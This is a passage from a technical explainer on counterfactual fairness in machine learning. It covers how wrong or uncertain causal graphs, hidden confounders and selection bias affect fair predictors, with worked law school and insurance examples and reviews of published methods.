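This result holds only for the whole effect of A. If the school accepts the part of the effect that goes through grades, the arrow between the scores matters again. The counterfactual test score is 34 if grades affect test scores and 36 if they don't, because without that arrow none of the six points comes through grades.

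### Which graphs the data can reject

In the table's third graph, A affects the test score only through grades, so students with the same grades would have the same average test score in both groups. The school can test this by regressing the test score on A and grades and checking whether the coefficient on A is zero. With 400 students and a standard deviation of 4 for u_L, the estimate would be about −4 with a standard error of 0.43, so the school could clearly reject the graph.

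The rejection assumes that grades and test scores share no hidden cause. If they do share one, the graph can still hold. The 0.4-point difference in grades must then produce the whole six-point gap in test scores, so each grade point is worth 15 test points. To match the association within each group, the hidden factors that raise grades would have to lower test scores, with a correlation of −0.78 between the errors. That seems implausible for two measures of academic performance, but it is consistent with the data. The counterfactual sample is again (3.4, 36), because 0.4 × 15 = 6.

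The first graph, the second graph, and the first graph with the arrow between the scores reversed all fit the data equally well. If its equations are linear and it wants to remove every effect of A, the school does not need to choose among them. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) also studies correlated errors between law school grades and test scores, but with polynomial equations, where the correlation can matter.

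The fifth row is more troubling because it changes the sample and still fits the data perfectly. The school can't tell from its records whether a hidden common cause accounts for none, half or all of the direct link between A and the test score, so the counterfactual score could be 36, 34 or 32, respectively. Data on more students would give a more precise estimate of the link's size but would not identify its source. For that, the school needs either a measurement of the suspected cause or outside knowledge, such as whether anything could influence A at all.

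Kusner and colleagues recommend treating whatever remains after such tests as conjecture, open to revision if someone later measures a hidden variable. The fourth row differs because no measurement can establish whether an effect through grades is fair.

### The red car with one more arrow

An arrow into the outcome leaves the samples unchanged but can still make a fair predictor unfair. In the red car example, regression on X and A gave a fair predictor because the preference for red cars did not affect accidents. Suppose now that it does:

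X = 2A + U

Y = 3U + X

The first equation gives U = X − 2A. Substituting this into the second gives

Y = 3(X − 2A) + X = 4X − 6A.

The equations contain no other noise, so regression recovers this formula exactly. Replacing X with 2A + U turns the formula into 4U + 2A, so changing A from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by 2. Before the extra arrow, the driver and the counterfactual sample both got 1.5. Now the driver, with A = 1 and X = 2.5, gets 4, while the counterfactual sample, still with A = 0 and X = 0.5, gets 2.

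The same substitution works for any linear model with this graph. If X = αA + βU and Y = γU + θX, with β not zero, the regression prediction is

Ŷ = (γ/β + θ)X − (αγ/β)A = (γ + βθ)U + αθA.

The last term disappears only if A does not affect X or X does not affect Y.

Kusner and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their supplement gives a different coefficient for U, γ − α²θVar(A)/(βVar(U)). With the numbers above, Var(A) = 0.25 and Var(U) = 1, that coefficient would be 2 and the prediction would be 2U + 2A. The outcome is exactly 4U + 2A, and a regression that can fit it exactly will do so, so the supplement's coefficient appears to be a mistake. Its formula for the university example has a similar problem. The term containing A is correct in both formulas, so the mistakes do not affect the argument about fairness.

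The insurer can make a fair prediction in this world by regressing accidents on U alone. This gives 4U + 1, which is 3 for both the driver and the counterfactual.

The insurer could discover that the original graph is wrong, because the groups would no longer have the same average accident rate. But it could not tell from the data whether A affects accidents through the preference for red cars or in some other way, since Y = 4U + 2A with no arrow from X fits just as well. That uncertainty would matter if the insurer considered it fair to charge more for a car that really is more dangerous, but not if it removes every effect of A.

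### Images made with and without a causal graph

*To do(x) or not to do(x)*, the medical imaging study from September 2026, varied both the graph and the method of generation, comparing three ways of altering an image. The fixed method changes one variable and holds all the others constant. The undirected method also changes the variables associated with it, regardless of which is the cause. The causal method changes only the variable and its descendants in an assumed graph.

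The researchers began with coloured pictures of handwritten digits, because they could choose the true graph. They made a dataset from each of four graphs, using variables such as the digit, the thickness of the stroke and the colours of the digit and background. They trained a model with each of three methods on each dataset, giving 12 models. They then altered one variable at a time, measured the others in the resulting image, and calculated how probable those values were under the true model. These are some of the results for a graph in which the digit affects the background colour, which affects the digit's colour. Scores closer to zero are better.

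| Variable changed | Variable measured | Fixed | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Background colour, which should change | −2.65 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Background colour | Digit's colour, which should change | −2.61 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Digit's colour | Background colour, which should not respond | −0.84 | −2.63 | −0.83 |

The fixed method failed when an effect should have changed with its cause, and the undirected method failed when a cause should have stayed the same. The causal method did well in both cases, but it had the correct graph.

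The researchers then reversed the arrows in one of the causal models while keeping the data the same. The reversed model did as badly as the worse of the other two methods in every comparison. When they changed a true cause, the model treated it as an effect and left the other variables unchanged, like the fixed method. Changing a true effect also altered its causes, as in the undirected method.

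The results were similar for chest X-rays. The team used the CheXpert collection of about 187,000 images and assumed that age affects pleural effusion and that both affect lung volume. Under this graph, adding or removing an effusion should not change the patient's apparent age. The average error in age was 3.5 years with the fixed method, 3.8 with the causal method and 9.7 with the undirected one. Changing lung volume should not affect whether there is an effusion, but the effusion status was wrong in 32% of images with the fixed method, 31% with the causal method and 56% with the undirected one. Because the true counterfactual X-rays are unknown, these tests can only check agreement with the assumed graph and can't show whether that graph is right.

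The direction of the arrows mattered less for a predictor's accuracy. The researchers added generated images to training sets with 21 combinations of bias and missing labels. Without the generated images, the average AUC for detecting effusion was 78.9%. Adding altered versions of real images raised it to 79.8% with the fixed method, 81.5% with the undirected method and 81.7% with the causal method.

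The undirected method did worst on fairness by age. On images from a different collection, altered images reduced the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups from 0.087 to 0.062 with the fixed method, 0.067 with the causal method and 0.077 with the undirected method.

The study suggests that fixed or undirected generation may be preferable when the graph is uncertain, but this advice suits a protected attribute less well. The fixed method only flips A, so our student's test score would stay at 30. Even the graph with a missing arrow raised it to 32.55. The undirected method is a better fallback if no other variable causes A or shares a cause with it, because everything associated with A is then its descendant. It would still go wrong in data on employed people, where it would change a person's age along with their sex.

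### Different graphs for the same records

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* tested many graphs. For each of the two datasets described here, the researchers resampled the training set 100 times and ran a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs that fit the data, on each resample. They then fitted linear equations to every graph the algorithm found. The first dataset was simulated, with two features and a protected attribute A that has no causes. The researchers counted how many people with an unfavourable prediction would get a favourable one if A changed from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for a logistic regression that used only the two features.

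| Restriction on the graphs | Average share who switch | 95% interval across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| No feature causes A | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| Further restrictions on the order | 57.6% | 50% to 62.6% |
| No arrow from A to the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

Putting A first in the order reduced the variance of the first feature's counterfactual values across graphs from 0.146 to 0.0026. Further restrictions made little difference, as the linear result predicts, and reduced the variance only to 0.0023.

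Forbidding the arrow from A to the first feature removed nearly all the measured unfairness, and the narrow interval made this wrong answer look reliable. Agreement among many graphs is therefore weak evidence if they all lack the same arrow.

On the COMPAS data, the team put race, age and sex before the other variables and obtained 352 graphs. Among people whom a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, changing race from white to black would reverse the prediction for 26.5% on average across the graphs, with an interval of only 24.5% to 29.1%. Some of this agreement comes from using linear equations, and none of the graphs allowed hidden common causes.

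Different discovery algorithms can disagree much more. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three of them on the same features of the Adult data. The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. GES also found a direct arrow from sex, but no path from race to income. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, left most of the arrows' directions unresolved. In its graph, marital status was the only one of the four personal traits they examined that had a fully directed path to income.

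A modeller who trusted the GES graph would conclude that race has no effect on income and that there is nothing to remove from the recorded outcome. Zanna and colleagues argue that the modeller can claim only that this procedure found no path from race to income in these data. The distinction matters especially because a missing arrow from A is one of the errors that change the samples.

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares an expert's graph with one produced by the FCI algorithm from the records of 299 heart failure patients. Gender was the protected attribute and death the outcome. The expert's graph had 27 links between variables. FCI found seven of them, plus four that were not in the expert's graph. No algorithm tested recovered more than ten of the expert's links.

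The FCI graph changed the role of almost every variable. In the expert's graph, gender affects death through variables such as diabetes, blood pressure and ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. With the FCI graph, only ejection fraction remained a mediator, and the analysis treated the others as sources of spurious association. A counterfactual patient would therefore have a new ejection fraction but keep the same diabetes status and blood pressure.

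The estimated direct effect of gender on death changed from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These sign changes are weak evidence, because the standard deviations with the expert's graph were above 39%. The expert's graph is also an uncertain benchmark, since it came from one specialist and the medical literature, and it contains loops that the usual discovery algorithms cannot represent.

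## Measuring how far a wrong graph could mislead

When several graphs fit the data equally well, the modeller can calculate how wrong the chosen graph would have to be to make the predictor unacceptably unfair. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis and trace it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They suppose that a hidden cause of a certain strength exists, recompute the result, and increase the strength until the conclusion fails. An expert then judges whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

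### Two models of the same students

Kilbertus and colleagues apply this idea to counterfactual fairness with two models. Model A is the modeller's guess, in which the error terms are independent. Model B has the same arrows, but its errors are correlated, as they would be if a hidden cause affected two features. Model B plays the part of the truth. For law school grades G and test scores L, the procedure is:

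1. Fit Model A, with G depending on A, and L depending on A and G.
2. Compute each student's residuals e under Model A, and train a predictor f of first-year results that uses only these residuals.
3. Choose a correlation p between the two errors and fit Model B to the same students.
4. Use Model B to carry out abduction, action and prediction, which gives each student a "true" counterfactual record.
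5. Put that record through Model A's equations, with the altered value of A, to get the residuals e′ that the school would compute for it.
6. Average ( f(e) − f(e′) )² over all students.

If Model A were correct, e and e′ would be equal and the average would be zero. Kilbertus and colleagues call this average "counterfactual unfairness". It is like the prediction gap, except that it squares the differences.

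With two features, the modeller repeats steps 3 to 6 over a grid of values of p. Each fit is fast because the algorithm alternates between updating the spreads of the errors and computing the best coefficients, which have an exact formula once the spreads are fixed. According to Kilbertus and colleagues, the worst case for a given limit on p occurs at the limit. The modeller should still try both signs of p, since negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones in their law school data. The modeller can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest correlation that would produce it.

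Searching a grid of correlations is impractical with many features. Ten features have 45 pairs of errors, so trying ten values per pair would require 10⁴⁵ fits. The modeller also can't simply set every correlation to the limit, because some combinations are impossible. If one error has correlation p with each of two others, and those two are uncorrelated, p cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71. With nine mutually uncorrelated errors instead of two, the maximum is 1/3.

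For these cases, Kilbertus and colleagues search with gradients. They write the matrix of correlations as

P = I + p_max (J − I) ∘ tanh(ZZᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones, ∘ multiplies entry by entry and Z is a matrix of adjustable numbers. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every correlation stays within the limit p_max. At each step, the algorithm refits Model B, measures the unfairness on a batch of people and changes Z in the direction that increases it fastest. The search may stop at a local peak, in which case the true worst case is higher than the reported one. The formula also doesn't guarantee that P is a possible correlation matrix.

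### What the experiments found

Kilbertus and colleagues applied the grid to the law school survey, with race as A. Unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1, where they suspect numerical instability.

They tried the gradient search on the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service. The task was to predict overall health from satisfaction with the organisation, with managers and with the job, each measured as an average of answers on a five-point scale. In their graph, race affects all three, satisfaction with the organisation affects the other two, and satisfaction with managers affects job satisfaction. They allowed any pair of errors to be correlated. The curve had the same shape, with an early rise, a plateau and a small rise at the end.

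In both datasets, the fair predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used all the features and one that left out race, at every correlation tested. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that fair predictors degrade less than standard ones, even under strong confounding.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because unfairness was measured differently for the ordinary predictors. For those, it is the average squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's predictions on the real records, with no counterfactuals involved. In the law school example with invented numbers, the predictor that uses A and both scores is always 0.25 away from the fair one, so its unfairness on this measure is 0.0625. A predictor that gives everyone 0.29 is perfectly fair, yet it scores about 0.065 on the same measure, which is slightly higher.

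### Is curvature what makes the correlation matter?

In linear additive models that remove the whole effect of A, the counterfactual sample doesn't depend on how the scores are related to each other. Kilbertus and colleagues use polynomial equations, whose degree they choose by five-fold cross-validation, but the algebra rules out attributing the unfairness they measure to the curves in these equations.

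Let g(a) be the average grade in group a, and r(a, G) the average test score of people in that group with grade G. Write d_G = G − g(A) for the grade error. If the errors are normal with correlation p and standard deviations σ_G and σ_L, the grade error predicts part of the test score error. Model B's equation for the test score must therefore be

L = r(A, G) − k d_G + d_L, with k = pσ_L/σ_G.

Abduction gives d_L = L − r(a, G) + k d_G. The counterfactual grade G′ has the same error d_G, so the prediction step gives

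L′ = r(a′, G′) − k d_G + L − r(a, G) + k d_G = L + r(a′, G′) − r(a, G).

The terms containing k cancel, whatever the shape of r. With p = 0.5, for example, the law school equation L = 20 − 4A + 5G becomes approximately L = 34.8 − 5.85A + 0.38G. Changing A from 1 to 0 still raises the test score by 5.85 + 0.38 × 0.4 = 6 points. The terms also cancel for the three indices in the health service survey, because every earlier variable in that graph has an arrow to every later one.

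An exact maximum likelihood fit should therefore show no unfairness at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that slight misspecification causes the early rise, but misspecification alone can't explain it, because the model can fit exactly the same distributions at every value of p. The penalty they place on large coefficients is a more likely cause. At p = 0.9, the law school equation needs coefficients of −10.6 on A and −11.5 on G to keep the total at six points. The penalty shrinks such large coefficients, which can change the total. Numerical error could also contribute. A run without the penalty would separate the two causes, but they do not report one.

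The correlation does matter when the school accepts some effects of A. If it accepts the effect through grades and removes only the direct effect on the test score, the correction for our student is 4 points at p = 0, 2.15 at p = −0.5 and 5.85 at p = 0.5. The average of the student's two predictions then ranges from 0.23 to 0.29. Kilbertus and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to path-specific fairness, where it seems more useful than in the case they tested. The correlation also matters if the graph wrongly omits an arrow from A.

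Kilbertus (2021) acknowledges in a later account, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, that the method covers only one type of hidden cause and assumes the arrows between observed variables are correct. A hidden cause that affects A itself is more dangerous for a predictor that removes every effect of A.

### Hidden causes of A

The law school example shows how to measure that danger. In terms of the recorded variables, its fair predictor is

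Ŷ = −1.75 + 0.3G + 0.03L + 0.3A.

Suppose that a share s of the difference between the groups in both scores comes from something that also influences A, and that A causes the rest. If A is race, this could be family wealth at birth. Changing A from 1 to 0 would then raise grades by 0.4(1 − s) and test scores by 6(1 − s). The prediction would change by 0.3(1 − s) − 0.3 = −0.3s, so the gap is 0.3s. The table compares this gap with those of two ordinary regressions.

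| Share of group difference not caused by A | Fair predictor | Scores only | Scores and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

The fair predictor is the only one whose gap grows with s, because it corrects for an effect that A doesn't have. It has a smaller gap than the regression on scores alone until s reaches about 54%. Judging whether s could be that large takes knowledge of the field, but recorded data can help. If adjusting for parents' income reduces the group differences by 10%, the unrecorded causes would have to explain more than four times as much for s to reach 54%.

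Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, handle hidden causes of A without assuming linear equations. Such a cause may also affect a mediator, the outcome, or a recorded confounder. They limit its strength with a number Γ. Among people with the same recorded confounders, learning the hidden cause's value can multiply or divide the odds that someone has a given value of A by at most Γ. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden cause. With Γ = 2 and two equally large groups, the odds can move from even to at most two to one in either direction.

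Suppose 40% of defendants with A = 1 have a prior conviction. Without hidden causes, 40% of all defendants would have one if everyone had A = 1. With Γ = 2 and groups of equal size, Schröder and colleagues' formula gives a range of 30% to 55%. They prove that their bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

They then train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst case within a chosen limit:

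minimise the prediction loss, subject to max( |upper bound|, |lower bound| ) ≤ γ.

The constraint applies separately to the direct effect of A, the indirect effect and the spurious association, each with its own limit γ. The table gives the bounds from a simulation with a hidden cause, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
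| Fair if there are no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Ordinary fair training achieved most of the improvement in the indirect effect. Worst-case training seems to have helped more with the direct effect, but the upper bound for ordinary fair training had a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, about as large as that improvement.

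Schröder and colleagues also used a US survey of prisoners to predict drug offenders' sentences. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences for both groups. Ordinary fair training might also have made the predictions similar, so this comparison does not show how much the protection against hidden causes added.

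Unlike counterfactual fairness, their criterion limits only average effects within groups, so opposite effects on different people can cancel.

### People missing from the data

Selection into the data can also make A and the background variables dependent, even if they are independent in the general population, as in the earlier example of applicants with a disability. For a model with independent background variables to give the right counterfactuals, Fawkes and colleagues want the modeller to justify one of three claims:

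- The data cover the whole population.
- People enter the data in a way that does not depend on both A and the features, as in a random sample.
- Selection depends on both, but in exactly the proportions that preserve independence.

Law school applicants meet neither of the first two conditions, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect the third to hold. They would not assume independence for race even in the general population, because race at birth is associated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood.

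They also derive a test. Write S = 1 for people in the dataset. If independence survives selection, then for any features x that occur among people with A = a,

P( S = 1 | X = x, A = a ) ≤ [ P(A = a | S = 1) P(A = a′) ] / [ P(A = a′ | S = 1) P(A = a) ].

The right-hand side is the overall chance that a person with A = a enters the dataset, divided by the same chance for a person with A = a′. In the Adult data, this ratio is about 0.475 for women, because the dataset contains far more men than women. Under the inequality, no type of woman could have more than a 47.5% chance of entering, even if men with the relevant background always entered. But the Adult dataset includes every census respondent who meets certain conditions, such as positive working hours and earnings above $100. A woman who meets them is certain to enter, so the data violate the inequality.

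Therefore, no model with independent background variables and no causes of A can give the right counterfactuals for sex in the Adult data, if "sex" means sex at birth. Many of the generators and training methods in this field have been tested on those data. Their accuracy figures are unaffected, but a small prediction gap there is little evidence of what would have happened to the same people had they been born another sex. The limit is 0.753 for women in the law school data and 0.421 in a German credit dataset. Fawkes and colleagues warn that failing to find a violation is not good evidence that such a model is right.

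Fawkes and colleagues also reject two narrower meanings for the counterfactual. The first covers only people who would have entered the data under either value of A, but nobody can identify them. The second changes A at the moment of application, but then, as with race perception, grades and test scores should stay the same. A better model would need information about people outside the dataset, such as how many men and women with given grades never applied.

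In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed benchmark datasets linked to real decisions and judged that 85% had selection bias. In 69%, the recorded outcome was a poor stand-in for the one of interest, as when performance reviews are used to measure the quality of an employee's work. In 85%, another policy of the organisation could affect the outcome, as when the interest rate a bank sets on a loan influences repayment. All the datasets had at least one of these problems.

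*The Fragility of Fairness* provides a general tool for bounding a fairness measure when the data may be biased. The user draws the bias as part of a causal graph and limits its strength, and an optimiser finds the smallest and largest values of the measure consistent with the data. These bounds remain valid even if the optimiser stops early, whereas stopping the gradient search of Kilbertus and colleagues early can understate how far a wrong graph could mislead. However, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Of the measures examined, demographic parity was the most robust, and measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the most fragile.

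The tool needs only A, the outcome and the prediction, each with a limited number of values. It can also express counterfactual fairness as the probability that changing A would change a person's prediction. But with so little information, the range of possible values for that probability can be wide. For example, if a predictor approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and A has no causes, the share of people whose decision would change could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

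### Training against several graphs

If the school can list the plausible graphs, it can train one predictor to be nearly fair under all of them. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues explain why the school should not require exact fairness. Each causal model produces its own counterfactuals and so adds its own constraint, and with enough different models, only a constant prediction satisfies every constraint.

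The law school example shows how quickly this happens. In the original graph, changing A from 1 to 0 adds 0.4 to the grade and 6 to the test score. In a rival graph where A affects the test score only through grades, it adds 0.4 and 2.55. A linear predictor αG + βL + γA is exactly fair in both only if

0.4α + 6β = γ and 0.4α + 2.55β = γ.

Subtracting gives β = 0, so the predictor must ignore the test score. A third graph with a different effect on grades would force it to ignore grades as well.

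Russell and colleagues therefore tolerate a small difference. A predictor f is (ε, δ)-approximately counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x, A = a and every other value a′,

P( | f(X(A←a), a) − f(X(A←a′), a′) | ≤ ε | X = x, A = a ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Changing A must change the prediction by at most ε, except with probability δ. The probability comes from abduction, so ε alone is enough for a model that gives a single counterfactual. In the example, a tolerance of about 0.052 is enough to keep the usual weights of 0.3 on grades and 0.03 on test scores, with γ = 0.248, halfway between the values the two graphs require.

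To train such a predictor, Russell and colleagues fit every causal model, draw counterfactual samples from each, and minimise

average loss on the real labels + λ Σⱼ average of max( 0, | f(x, a) − f(x̌ⱼ, a′) | − ε ).

The sum runs over the models, and x̌ⱼ is a person's counterfactual sample under model j. If a model gives several samples for one person, the penalty averages over them. The penalty is zero for differences smaller than ε. The modeller tries increasing values of λ and keeps the smallest one that meets the requirement. Training finds the best solution for any given λ if the predictor is linear in its weights and the loss is convex, as in linear or logistic regression.

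Russell and colleagues tested the method on black and white law students, using the Level 2 model with latent knowledge and the Level 3 model with error terms. They trained on 80% of the students and chose λ so that the requirement held for 95% of people under both models. Test error rose as they reduced ε, so they could control how much accuracy they gave up for fairness by choosing ε.

For the COMPAS data, they used two causal models that differ in whether a defendant's criminal record directly influences the COMPAS score. Logistic regression and a three-layer neural network both predicted reoffending much better than a constant prediction when δ was small, and approached the accuracy of unconstrained predictors as ε grew. The neural network gained more accuracy from a larger δ, though logistic regression matched it when δ was 0.5 and ε was at least 0.13. A δ of 0.5 gives weak protection,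 since a person's prediction may change by more than ε in half of the draws.

The models in these experiments disagree about hidden variables and about arrows into one feature. Both law school models have arrows from race to the two scores. If race and the scores share a hidden cause, neither model represents it, so training against both models does not protect against this error.

### Averaging predictors or pooling graphs

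A school that considers the first graph 90% likely could instead train a predictor for each graph and average them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the linear example, with the same weights on the scores, the average has a gap of 0.01 under the first graph but 0.09 under the second. Russell and colleagues object to averaging because it leaves a larger gap under the less likely graph, and because a regulator may want a limit on the worst case. Their method doesn't weight the models by likelihood, so an unlikely model on the list constrains the predictor as much as a likely one.

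Pooling combines the graphs themselves. In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) have the experts vote on each possible arrow. Voting on arrows separately can produce a loop. For example, if three experts draw X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X and Z → X → Y, the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X each win two to one. A theorem by Bradley, Dietrich and List shows that no voting rule avoids this problem while accepting every possible graph, treating all arrows alike and giving no single expert all the power. Zennaro and Ivanovska give up the equal treatment of arrows, starting with those closest to the prediction and adding an arrow only if it creates no loop.

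Their example is a computer science department choosing doctoral students, with gender as A. Two professors, Alice and Bob, agree that gender affects work experience. Alice alone thinks that it also affects the applicant's previous department, which in turn affects the final mark. The result depends on the order of two operations:

| Order | Features left for the predictor |
|---|---|
| Remove descendants of gender from each graph, then pool | Cover letter |
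| Pool the graphs, then remove descendants of gender | Department, mark and cover letter |

Removing first is the safe option because the predictor uses only features that no expert considers a descendant of A, so it is exactly fair under every expert's graph. But a single unreliable expert can eliminate most of the features. Pooling first keeps an arrow only if both professors agree on it, so Alice's arrow from gender to department disappears. The predictor can then use more information, but it is unfair if Alice is right.

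The test in the companion paper *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) obscures this risk. The paper's method pools first and then averages each expert's predictions over the removed features. The test compares a woman and a man whose records are otherwise identical. Alice's original model scores them 4.72 and 2.72, and Bob's scores them 3.34 and 2.84. After pooling, Alice's model gives both applicants 3.02 and Bob's gives both 2.31. Each model had to score the two applicants equally because their remaining inputs are the same. The test changes gender but leaves the department unchanged, whereas in Alice's model changing gender can change the department and therefore the mark.

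Russell and colleagues' penalty works better when experts disagree about the size of an effect, because it can keep a feature and correct for most of A's influence on it. Removing features first requires no equations, so it suits experts who can say which features A affects but not by how much.

### An order of checks

Selection comes first, because no later check can repair data from the wrong people. A school could proceed as follows:

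1. Write down how people enter the data and whom the predictor will serve. If A affects entry, look for data on the people left out.
2. List every feature without an arrow from A, and test whether the data contradict its absence. If A has no causes and the answer is unclear, draw the arrow.
3. Suppose that hidden causes of A explain 10%, 25% and 50% of the group differences, and recompute the prediction gap each time. Find the share at which the predictor becomes no fairer than a simple regression.
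4. If some effects of A are acceptable, vary the error correlation between the accepted mediator and the features it influences.
5. Compute the gap under every graph that an informed critic might propose. If the worst gap exceeds the tolerance, train against all of these graphs and measure the loss of accuracy.

The school should publish the graphs it tried, its reasons for ruling out others, and the range it considered for each hidden cause. For each graph, it should give the average and largest gaps and the number of decisions that would change. It should also say whether each worst case is a proven bound or only the worst case a search found. For the predictor in the example, the most informative figure would be the 54% break-even point, because a critic can dispute it without refitting anything.

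## Working with an unknown or partly known graph

When nobody can list the plausible graphs, the modeller can try to learn the graph from the records. Many causal discovery algorithms test which variables are independent of each other, both overall and among people who share the values of other variables. The results determine the direction of only some arrows.

### What data alone can settle

Suppose the car insurer installs tracking devices and can now record aggressiveness, U, alongside race, A, and the preference for red cars, X. Race and aggressiveness are independent among drivers as a whole, but not among drivers with the same X. For example, at X = 2.5, drivers with A = 1 have U = 0.5 and drivers with A = 0 have U = 2.5. The only graph of these three variables that gives this pattern is A → X ← U, so the data are enough to establish that X is a descendant of A and U is not.

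Other patterns settle nothing. Suppose a school finds that A is associated with test scores L, but not among students with the same grades G. Three graphs imply this:

A → G → L

A ← G → L

A ← G ← L

Both scores descend from A in the first graph and neither does in the other two, so whether G and L descend from A is undecided. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Researchers draw the class as one diagram, a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG). It has an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every graph in the class and a plain line where the direction varies. The CPDAG for these three graphs is A — G — L.

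One diagram can contain all three kinds of feature. Suppose the insurer also records each driver's neighbourhood, H, which is associated with race but unrelated to X and U among drivers of the same race. The diagram is then H — A → X ← U, and H is undecided. The modeller knows that moving house does not change a person's race, and can therefore replace H — A with A → H.

All of this assumes that no effects cancel exactly, that selection has not distorted the data and that there are no hidden common causes. If race and the preference for red cars shared a hidden cause but race had no effect on the preference, the tests would give the same results, and the algorithm would wrongly label the preference a definite descendant of race.

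### Fair prediction from a partial graph

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, give an algorithm that sorts features into these three kinds. (A different team developed the symmetric summary.) For each feature T, the algorithm collects the neighbours of A that could begin a chain of arrows from A to T, ignoring chains that have a shortcut. If it finds none, T is a certain non-descendant. If A has an arrow to at least one of these neighbours, T is a certain descendant.

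If A has only plain lines to these neighbours, the answer depends on whether the neighbours are linked to each other. Suppose lines join A to B and to D, B and D are not linked, and both have arrows into T. The two lines cannot both be arrows into A, because B → A ← D would leave the same kind of trace in the data as the red car graph. At least one arrow must therefore leave A, so T is certainly a descendant of A, even though B and D are each undecided. If every pair of these neighbours is linked, all the lines could be arrows into A without leaving that trace, so T may or may not be a descendant of A.

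A predictor that uses only features that do not descend from A in any graph in the class is counterfactually fair under every graph in the class. A relaxed version adds the features that descend from A in some of the graphs but not others. It has more information, but it is only sure to be fair if the added features do not descend from A in the true graph.

If A has no causes, every undirected edge at A becomes an arrow pointing away from it, so the algorithm never reaches the last case and leaves no feature undecided. Zuo, Liu and colleagues conclude that the modeller can then achieve fairness as if the full graph were known.

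In that situation, the modeller hardly needs a discovery algorithm, because under the same assumptions a feature descends from A exactly when it is associated with A. An association between two variables requires a path between them on which no two arrows point into the same variable. If the path starts with an arrow out of A, every later arrow must point the same way, so the variable at the other end descends from A.

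Causal discovery is therefore most useful for attributes that may have causes of their own, such as religion or disability. For race and sex at birth, separating descendants from non-descendants is easier than building the predictor afterward. There may be no non-descendants to use, as in the law school data, and computing counterfactual scores requires equations as well as a graph.

### A method for graphs that contain errors

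At the AAAI conference in 2026, Su, Tan and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, presented CF-ICG, a method that keeps all the features and limits the worst case instead. It has three steps:

1. Learn only the part of the diagram next to A, and use independence tests to sort the other features into the three kinds.
2. Consider every possible set of descendants, and calculate upper and lower bounds on how far changing A could change the predictions for people with given features.
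3. Train an ordinary predictor on everything, then randomly change some of its outputs. Choose the probabilities of these changes to lose as little accuracy as possible while keeping the bounds within a limit, 0.05 by default.

The method never generates a counterfactual sample. If two of the features that define a group may or may not be descendants, there are four possible sets of descendants. Ten such features give 1,024 possible sets, which is still far fewer than the number of graphs in a large class.

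Su and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated data in which two features defined four groups. The true effect of changing A was within the bounds for every group, but the bounds included zero for three of the four. In one of those three, the true effect was 0.211 and the bounds were −0.023 to 0.232, so they could not show that the predictor was unfair in that group.

The experiments compared predictors on simulated data with 20 variables and on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute A. Unfairness here is the difference between predictions in the real and counterfactual worlds.

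| Predictor | Simulated accuracy | Simulated unfairness | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 85.7% | 0.211 | 78.7% | 0.193 |
| Without A | 85.5% | 0.170 | 78.0% | 0.153 |
| Certain non-descendants | 79.5% | 0.057 | 70.4% | 0.097 |
| Certain non-descendants and undecided features | 80.6% | 0.062 | 71.2% | 0.116 |
| CF-ICG | 83.5% | 0.044 | 75.3% | 0.043 |
| True non-descendants | 77.9% | 0 | 68.5% | 0 |

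With a correct diagram, the third row would have no unfairness. Its unfairness score of 0.057 on the simulated data probably comes from descendants of A that the discovery algorithm mistook for non-descendants. That would also explain why this predictor is more accurate than the one that uses the true non-descendants. CF-ICG was only 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the predictor that used everything, and it was fairer than both feature-selection methods.

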